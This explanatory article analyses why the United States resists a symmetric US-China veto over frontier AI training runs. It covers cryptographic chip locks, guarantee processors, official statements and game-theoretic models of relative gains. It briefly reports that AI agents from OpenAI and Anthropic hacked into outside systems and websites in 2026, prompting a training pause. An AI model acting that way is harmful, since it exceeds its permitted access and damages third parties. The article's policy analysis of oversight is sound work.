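# Why the leading AI power resists a symmetric veto over frontier AI training

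## What is a symmetric veto over frontier AI training?

A symmetric veto over frontier AI training is a proposed arrangement in which each of two rival states can block the other's frontier training runs on the same terms. A frontier training run is one meant to produce a model more capable than any that exists. The two states are the United States, the leader, which has the most capable AI, and China, the follower, whose best models trail by months. Companies in either country would need the other country's consent to carry out such a run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report that the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describes several versions, all of which would be enforced through AI chips.

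### Why the chips

To train a model, a developer runs data through it while computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the output. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would take more than three hundred years to do that much computation, while ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would take about twelve days. Developers therefore connect very large numbers of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the computation that goes into frontier systems.

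Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical, draw power and come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is about ten thousand H100s. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Two governments that wanted a lock on every new chip would have to deal with only a handful of factories.

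This reasoning gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer resources. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and Ansari warns that if the method keeps scaling, large runs could stop being physically visible within a decade. Frontier runs still need huge clusters, so chips remain the best place to apply a veto to them.

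The lock would be cryptographic. A government holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages, and the chip carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. A keyholder is a party whose signature the chip needs before it will do a given kind of work. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a circuit for this on paper. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across the chip, each responsible for some minor but essential job such as routing data. Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it out, and the keyholder signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then drops by one with every operation. At zero the block stops, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.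 Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

The keyholder shuts the chip down by withholding the next licence. This design doesn't use an "off" signal because the chip's owner could block it.

### Three forms of the veto

An operating-licence veto applies to the chips themselves. Each bloc of states holds a key to much of the other's AI compute and can disable that compute by refusing to renew its licence. Aarne and Petrie call this the simplest kind of mutual veto. It is simple because it works without identifying what a chip is computing. It is also very blunt, because a refusal aimed at one training run could stop the same chips from serving a bank or a hospital.

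Under a frontier-run veto, the chips need the keyholders' signatures only for a novel type of training run that advances the frontier or, in a variant, for a new and larger deployment of an existing model. Aarne and Petrie consider this more targeted but difficult to implement. Something in or beside the chip has to detect such a run. Their candidate is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a second processor sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this "guarantee processor" would count operations, exchange authenticated records with its counterparts on other chips, and wipe its secret keys if somebody broke the seal.

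A rule-change veto applies one level up, to the rules that the guarantee processors enforce. In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose, any new rule needs the signatures of all of a small set of "approvers", probably major states, so any one of them can block it. The veto's effect depends on the rules already in force. If they permit frontier runs, a state that wants to keep training can block every new limit, so new limits can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. But Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that initially forbid everything above a moderate amount of computation, with exceptions added one at a time. Each exception then needs every approver's signature, so the rule-change veto also works as a veto on training above that amount.

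Rules would also expire, for instance after three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock. An approver could then halt the industry by signing nothing, unless the treaty had a deadlock rule specifying what the chips do when the keyholders fail to agree. Aarne and Petrie mostly treat this as a fault to design around, but they allow that one could embrace it on the grounds that AI development may affect everyone's survival and ought to have the consent of all the major stakeholders.

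### One training run, from request to refusal

Suppose the frontier-run veto requires one American and one Chinese signature for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a company in Texas wants to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. These numbers are invented, but Petrie and colleagues describe components that could be used to build such a procedure.

The company sends Washington and Beijing a description of the run, stating how much computation it will use, on which chips, and for what kind of model. The guarantee processors can back up some of these claims without revealing the rest. For example, they could certify that the total computation will stay under a stated figure while keeping the exact figure private.

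After Washington signs, Beijing can sign too, or it can ask for something first. It might ask for the results of a safety test run inside the sealed hardware, where the Chinese side never sees the model and the company never sees the questions. It might also ask for something unrelated to the model, because the hardware checks only whether a signature is valid, not why it was given.

If Beijing signs, the company passes both signatures to its chips, the guarantee processors check them, and training goes ahead. The permission may well be time-limited, in which case the company would have to renew it during a run lasting several months, and Beijing would get to decide more than once.

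If Beijing refuses or never answers, the chips keep running other workloads. If the company starts the training run anyway, the guarantee processors add up the operations across the cluster and block any that would take the total past 10²⁷. A Chinese company planning a run in Guizhou would face the same procedure and would need Washington's signature instead of Beijing's.

The company could cheat by building its model as a "mixture of experts", a set of separate networks that each handle part of the input, and training each expert as if it were a separate small model. Petrie and colleagues concede that the chips would have no straightforward way to detect this, but expect smaller experts to make a weaker system. The company could also use older chips that have no lock, so a hardware veto still needs a registry of those chips and people to inspect them.

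### How a veto differs from its neighbours

Under a symmetric veto, any frontier training run may proceed once both sides have signed. A mutual pause instead stops both sides' frontier runs together. A fixed cap sets the same ceiling for everyone in advance and gives no state a say over runs below it. Inspection without the power to block lets each side see what the other is doing but leaves the response to diplomacy or retaliation. A threat of sabotage, such as the "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, also deters a rival's run, but it does so through the prospect of an attack on the run and has no agreed procedure. Aarne and Petrie describe the logic of their veto as a less explosive variant of such a threat, "both literally and figuratively".

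Inspection is by far the most popular of these among people who draft treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors, four required some authority's approval before training, and four included kill-switches. Even pre-training approval is not a symmetric veto if a joint body can grant it over one rival's objection, because a symmetric veto requires each rival's consent.

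Aarne and Petrie expect the veto to give lagging states leverage to negotiate for the leading states to slow down or share technology. They do not expect states to use it regularly. They list it among their "balance-of-power guarantees", assurances that AI will not greatly change the relative strength of the major states, along with measures such as compute caps and a single shared international project. The veto's terms would be identical for both sides, but its stated purpose is to help whichever side is behind.

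### The state of the hardware

No symmetric veto exists, and at present nobody could install one. Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rated multiparty cryptographic control of training runs "speculative". It has no prototype, and it is still unclear who should sign, how to manage the keys, what to do if a signatory does not respond, and how much delay the signing would add.

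Ansari ranks the components a little higher, classing off-switches and guarantee processors as technically plausible but without working prototypes. On-chip metering, which would count the operations in a training run and which a veto on frontier runs would rely on, is in the same class. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. Until then, much of the world's compute would be outside the veto. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful about one flexHEG design, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then retrofit to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari graded it as still at the research stage.

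Some useful hardware security features are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has identity keys fused in at manufacture, checks the signature on its own firmware, and can report its configuration in a form outsiders can verify. But Nvidia built these features to protect customers who share a cloud. Enforcing a treaty against another state is harder, because that state has physical access to the chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) points out that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks altogether, and that new security features take years to get into hardware.

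How much that matters depends on the attack. A state with a good semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat the lock on a few of its own chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands, one by one. The more serious danger is a backdoor added at the design stage or the factory. Each rival would be accepting a lock on its own computers that the other might have rigged. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs disagree. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If the inspectors sample one in a thousand, their chance of catching at least one of *n* rigged devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63 percent if a thousand are rigged. Sampling at that rate gives decent protection against large-scale tampering but very little against a handful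 of bad chips.

At the end of 2026, companies and legislators are working on the more modest goal of finding out where chips are. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to prove the location of their chips with its Fleet Intelligence system. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may fold into its annual defence legislation, would require some form of location check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

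Knowing where a chip is does not give anyone the power to stop it, and the bill's sponsors have been careful to separate the two. The advocacy page *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by quoting its text, under which it cannot be read as requiring anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

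## Has the United States actually rejected a symmetric veto?

The United States has not explicitly rejected a symmetric veto, because the idea comes from researchers and no government appears to have formally proposed it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes a milder suggestion from the Chinese side, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could do serious harm. Joint testing would not by itself let either state stop the other's training.

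American resistance to the veto is therefore an inference from what officials have said about weaker kinds of shared control, and from what the two governments agreed to and left out when their presidents met three times in 2026. The inference is reasonable, because a government that won't accept shared rules is unlikely to accept a shared power to stop training. But some of the American officials' reasons for refusing weaker arrangements would not apply to a veto that also bound China, so it matters who said what about which arrangement.

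### What officials have said

The administration's main AI strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, treats AI as a race. In its opening pages President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and a later chapter contains instructions for officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan also favours open models, which anyone can download and adapt. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), quotes the plan's claim that such models have "geostrategic value". None of these passages concerns a veto, but the administration would have a hard time reconciling them with letting Beijing approve American training runs.

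Two months later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Read literally, his statement objects only to control by international bodies, though people often cite it as the American answer to any kind of shared control. Two governments could run a symmetric veto between themselves without such a body, and Washington would hold one of the two vetoes.

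Trump returned to the theme on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. Yet when he met Xi Jinping the same day, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, according to the Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).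 He seems willing to cooperate with China on AI as long as the cooperation is not described as regulation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the trade negotiations from which the AI talks grew, is the official who has come closest to addressing the question. When someone raised the idea of a pause at a public event on 8 September 2026, he answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That objection would no longer apply if China could be made to stop and the United States could check that it had, and a working veto would achieve both. The Center for American Progress suggested that an optimist could read Bessent as saying that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, and a pessimist as saying that nothing would.

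Bessent's later remarks support the pessimist. On 20 November he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This reason for refusing a veto would remain even if China agreed to a treaty, because Beijing could use the veto to stop American laboratories from extending their lead.

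The administration's conduct is consistent with this. Four days before that interview, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again, extending the restrictions to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own. A government that believes this has little reason to give China a check on American training in return for a check on Chinese training, which it thinks export controls already provide.

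In 2026 the administration accepted that the US government may hold back a frontier model. A June executive order encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. The same month, officials used export controls against Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic withdrew them from public availability. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system. These measures deal with who may use a finished model, and the United States alone decides. Still, they make it harder to explain American resistance to a symmetric veto as a simple dislike of regulation.

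### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The United States and China had talked about AI before Trump's second term. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent mostly technical experts, the Chinese sent mostly diplomats, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

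Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Asia Society found it significant that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit while Washington had issued no matching statement.

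American proposals over the following months continued to focus mainly on dangers from hackers, terrorists or other third parties. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The United States also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. A symmetric veto would address a different worry, that the rival's own training run is dangerous.

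The September summit produced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which commentators compared to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. The White House announced them on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council followed the next day with almost the same wording. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the State Council's text uses the term AI.

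Neither government's wording on the dialogue and the channel mentions limits on training, inspections or a need for the other's consent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the new working-level contacts were worth having.

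Trump called the summit a success "for both China and the US", but he did not present it as a step towards restraint. He had said that the main thing in the AI race was to beat China. He had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's language sounds more compatible with a veto than Trump's, but "human control" does not commit China to anything specific, and Xi could endorse it without accepting that Americans might exercise that control.

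The White House promised the next round of the dialogue "by November", while Beijing's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), was "in November". It is unclear whether the round took place. Xiong reported that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more coordination against AI security risks. Xiong did not mention a session of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

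Bessent announced something new from Shenzhen when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. The agreement appears in Bessent's account but not in Xinhua's, so it may be less firm than he made it sound.

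Even taken at full value, the promise is very different from a veto. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. The Shenzhen promise looks similar. Bessent stressed that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect it and that it had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was possible. So far, the United States has made promises to China about AI that it could keep without slowing down, which would not be true of a veto over frontier training runs.

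Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Those who want to stay ahead

Americans outside the government hold more varied views than the official statements suggest, but few of those who argue for talks with China argue for anything as strong as a veto.

Those who put American primacy first think the world is safest when the United States has the best models. They reason, roughly as Bessent does, that China will not stop, that its models already help attackers, and that the country with better models can find and repair its own weaknesses before others exploit them. On this view, slowing down is itself dangerous. The argument depends a good deal on the claim that China will not stop. If China could be held to a limit, they would need another reason to refuse one, such as distrust of any verification or the belief that American control over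 AI is better for the world than shared control.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead in AI as large as possible. But he also thinks talks with China should aim at safety agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He sees no conflict between the two, as long as the safety talks leave export controls alone. Limits agreed in advance are closer to a fixed cap than to a veto, though, because Washington would know what it was giving up when it signed, rather than finding out as each training run was approved or blocked.

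### Those who want technical talks only

MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire is asking for too much. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce three risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source developers from the talks. They also warn against even considering a deal in which the United States would sell China better chips and China would restrain its open models.

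This draws on an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two countries should act in "parallel". Each would explain what it was doing about a risk, then do what it thought sensible. Neither would adopt a test or hold back a model only because the other had agreed to do so. This is very different from a symmetric veto, because neither country could block the other's training.

Parallel action could start at once, since neither side has to trust the other or change its laws. But it doesn't address Bessent's complaint, because exchanging best practices gives the United States no assurance that China won't race ahead while American laboratories hold back. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the talks might eventually cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models, after a gradual process has restored some trust. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom they quote, would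 bring in red lines sooner. He hopes for a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define them around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models.

Asia Society notes that neither government has an institution that can both evaluate a frontier model and make a binding decision about it, which is a practical problem for all of these plans and most of all for a veto. The best American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body that cannot license a model or stop its release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the Center's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Agencies with more authority, such as the National Security Agency, were built for other work. China has a similar gap, with expertise and authority spread over different ministries.

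If a Chinese company asked Washington to approve a large training run next month, it isn't obvious who in the American government would understand the request, judge the risk and have the authority to answer. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. These would only in the most optimistic case cover loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

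### Those who want to talk about loss of control

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, would put that subject first. In September it urged American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts directly whether they were open to "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberately moderating the speed of AI development. It argued that time was the scarce resource for keeping AI under control, and that the two governments could help create more of it.

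The Center bases its case on self-interest, including that of the Chinese Communist Party, and does not think this requires trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. The party probably worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors than about its own laboratories, which it believes it can manage. American officials should therefore begin by explaining what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and take questions.

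It called for five results from the September talks: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a working group on pacing, a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a statement by the two presidents about loss of control. The summit produced the emergency channel and a continuing dialogue. The dialogue resembles the proposed working group, but neither government's announcement mentions pacing.

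Even this programme is some distance from a veto. The Center wants the two sides to show each other how they use tests and restrictions, and says the United States would need to consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism with Beijing. It also thinks American laboratories might sensibly publish some safety research whether or not China does the same, because safer Chinese models would be good for Americans too. That reasoning is the opposite of relative-gains thinking, in which a state cares about what it wins or loses compared with its rival.

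### Those who want a verified slowdown

The strongest calls for slowing down have come from inside the industry. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The letter did not specify how the pacing should work, which presumably made people more willing to sign it.

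Anthropic has since said, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it would be good for everyone if AI companies soon had a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". OpenAI's chief scientist has since said that the best way forward includes "coordinating to slow down future development as needed". Both companies had already paused training on new models in July after their systems hacked outside websites, but they largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause.

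These statements matter because they come from the companies that a veto would bind and contradict the idea that everyone at the American frontier wants to go as fast as possible. The word "verifiable" in Anthropic's version is important because a slowdown that outsiders could check would begin to answer Bessent's objection that China won't stop. But Anthropic describes a mechanism for "the industry" to adopt. A company can want its competitors to slow down with it, under rules that everyone can check, and still not want a foreign government to decide whether it can train its next model.

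Anthropic has been cautious about China. When it found that its Mythos model could uncover unknown weaknesses in software, it kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations repair their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

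## Why does a symmetric veto cost the leader more than the follower?

A symmetric veto would give the United States and China the same right to block frontier training runs, but for now American companies carry out most of them. A country whose models are months behind has little occasion to attempt one. Beijing would therefore have American requests to consider from the first day, while Washington would have little to refuse until a Chinese developer tried to move past the American frontier.

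### Where the veto applies

China could catch up to the frontier without needing anyone's approval. Its companies could train models that were each much better than the last, and none would count as a frontier run as long as an American laboratory had reached the same capability first. The veto would restrain both countries in practice only once they drew level.

How much more a veto constrains the leader depends partly on what triggers it. A threshold in FLOP also applies to a follower trying to repeat what the leader did a year earlier, so it is less lopsided than a threshold in capability. A veto over rule changes can even favour the leader, which can keep blocking new limits if the existing rules permit frontier runs. The leader's disadvantage comes from a default that bars every state from advancing without consent while only the leader is in a position to advance.

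The United States would probably make the follower's arguments in a field where it was behind. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and also cap their numbers of robots, a field in which China leads. The review *plan a by ai 2040* predicts that the robot caps would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, partly because the United States would object to basing them on the number of robots each country already had.

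### What a refusal would do

If Beijing vetoes one American run, the American frontier stays where it is while Chinese developers keep training, and they only have to reach a level already shown to be possible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause that holds the gap fixed, but if the leader halts alone, a follower six months behind catches up in about 12 months.

If the hardware works and nobody cheats, the veto can end the United States' lead in training but cannot put it behind China. Once China draws level, its next step forward is a frontier run too, and Washington can refuse it. A tie is therefore the worst result the United States has to fear from the veto alone, and the best China can get from it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, gives this as one of China's reasons to accept joint regulation: China is losing the race,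 so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

Even then, the leader and the follower would be tied only in the quality of their models. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with more chips could still gain economic and military advantages by running equally good models more widely. The leader would keep this advantage unless the treaty also limited total computing power.

Beijing could benefit from the veto even if it rarely refused. A delay hurts the leader and helps the follower, so the leader has to take a threat of refusal seriously. If Washington expected a refusal to shorten its lead by four months, it would have reason to concede anything worth up to those four months for a signature. It might offer chips, access to a model, or an agreement to train more slowly. Washington could not make the same threat, because no Chinese run would need its signature yet.

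Aarne and Petrie intend the veto for such bargaining. But they worry that if chips lock once their rules expire, an approver could "extract excessive concessions" from the others. In their worst case, an approver secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips and refuses to sign for anyone else's. They also report the opposite view, that such leverage might be a good way to make the other approvers share the benefits of AI more evenly or take more care.

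Beijing could also ask for a concession on tariffs or Taiwan. Even from the requests it approved, Beijing would learn what American companies were about to train.

### Why a state may refuse a deal that makes it better off

An obvious answer to the leader is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than a few months' lead. If the veto makes a catastrophe less likely, both countries are better off, which in international relations is called an absolute gain. Whether that is enough to persuade them depends on how much each also cares about its gains relative to the other's.

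Grieco (1988) made the classic case for taking relative gains seriously in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He defended the realist view that states cooperate less than their shared interests would suggest, because no authority above them can protect them from one another. A partner that gains more from a deal today may be a stronger enemy later. He wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is how much it cares about the gap between them.

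Suppose a veto is worth 2 to the United States, all of it from greater safety, and 5 to China, which gets the same safety and a chance to catch up. If k, the weight a country gives to the gap between its rival's gain and its own, is zero, the United States accepts because it gains 2. If k is 1, its utility is 2 − (5 − 2), or −1, and it refuses a deal that would have left both countries better off. It refuses whenever k is above two-thirds. China gains more than the United States, so a positive k makes the deal more attractive to China.

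The formula doesn't specify where k comes from. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, thought that political scientists had been too quick to treat k as a matter of preference, some assuming that states care about relative gains and others that they don't. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but an advantage gained in one period may help a state use force in the next. If the losses from fighting are low enough to make force a real option, the states behave as if they cared about relative gains, and cooperation breaks down. If those losses are too high, the same states cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a commentary on Powell's work, argues that the familiar division between the two kinds of gain obscures more than it clarifies.

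Powell's version fits AI well, because people fear a lead mostly for what the leader could do with it. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy 100 percent. After ten years China's economy would be about a thousand times its original size, an absolute gain beyond anything in history. But the American economy would have grown about nine times as much, and the essay says the United States could then easily crush China. China therefore wants a veto for much the same reason that America refuses one.

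*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. When there are only two, one state's relative gain is the other's loss, whereas a state with several rivals may fall behind the rest if it refuses a good deal with one. By this logic, relative gains would be a greater obstacle to a veto shared by the United States and China alone than to one shared among several states.

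### What each side would rather have

The leader might accept that its AI frightens other countries and still offer them a guarantee that would constrain it less than a veto. Aarne and Petrie contrast balance-of-power guarantees, such as the veto, with narrower sovereignty guarantees. A sovereignty guarantee promises only that one state's AI will not threaten another's independence or nuclear deterrent, even if the first state becomes far richer and more advanced.

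Aarne and Petrie call balance-of-power guarantees "a big ask". To give one, the leader has to either hold back from developing a very large technological advantage or share it. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep most of the benefits of further progress as long as it gave up certain ways of using them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that leading states would "vastly prefer" to give a sovereignty guarantee, if they could make it credible.

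A promise by the leader not to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent would be hard to make credible. A state could promise not to build particular weapons that would do this, such as very advanced missile defences, and inspectors might be able to check some of those promises. But AI might also lead to weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and to rule those out, inspectors would eventually have to watch the leader's whole research system. The leader could instead promise to deploy only defensive systems, such as drones trained to refuse any part in an attack, but Aarne and Petrie count this among their most speculative ideas.

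If the follower accepts a sovereignty guarantee and lets the leader carry on, it may discover the dangerous new weapon only when it is already far behind in wealth and technology. It would then have little left to bargain with except its nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a lagging state to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while its military and economic strength still gives it leverage.

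How much the follower needs either guarantee depends on what the leader could do to it with more advanced AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, would probably leave nuclear deterrence in place. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need an enormously complex plan that it could never test under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. On this view, a country with a huge economic and military advantage still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

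If Fearon is right, China already has much of what a sovereignty guarantee would give it. That makes a veto less urgent for China, but it also makes the American lead less valuable, because the lead could not protect the United States from Chinese missiles. In Powell's model, fighting would still be too destructive to be a real option, so both countries should care less about relative gains, though they may not see it that way. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A false belief that a rival is about to escape deterrence could be as dangerous as a true one.

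### A model of the decision to join

Aarne and Petrie put the choice into a small model, which they designed for comprehensive AI agreements in general. Two states each decide whether to join an agreement or race. An equal agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If they race, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that ruins both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, and this is worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, one state wins and gets *U*, while the loser gets 0. For a state whose chance of winning is *w*, racing is worth

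*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w*

and the state prefers to race if this comes to more than 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider a *U* of up to 1.5 reasonable. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put *U* between 2 and 10, while one content with what it had would put it close to 1. For *p* they suggest at least 10 percent. They start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise that figure because an uncoordinated race would be riskier than the average future and because smaller catastrophes also count.

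If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, with *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it. The agreement is worth only 1, so the leader refuses. The follower has a 20 percent chance, which makes racing worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it, so it accepts. By joining, the leader would lose 0.08 and the follower would gain 0.73. The follower's gain seems large enough to compensate the leader, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could win the leader over with concessions.

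The leader's refusal depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. It joins if *p* is above a break-even risk of 1 − 1/(*U* × *w*), which is 16.7 percent in this example and 37.5 percent if *U* is 2. Aarne and Petrie remark that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might want to join, but this is true only above the break-even risk, and their illustrative values fall below it. Their inequality also implies that no state would race, whatever its odds, if *p* were greater than 1 − 1/*U*, not 1/*U* as they state. With *U* at 1.5, that threshold is a third rather than two-thirds, so the model is more favourable to agreement than they say.

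The follower's choice is much less sensitive to small changes in the estimates. With a 10 percent risk and a 20 percent chance of winning, it would prefer to race only if *U* were above about 5.6. The leader, by contrast, would change its mind if it lowered its estimate of its chance of winning from 80 percent to 70 percent.

### Changing the assumptions

This result depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, because a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Setting the value of defeat above 0 or making catastrophe worse would each correct the model, but the two changes have opposite effects on the leader. The table shows the example under different assumptions, with the risk kept at 10 percent and the leader's chance of winning at 80 percent.

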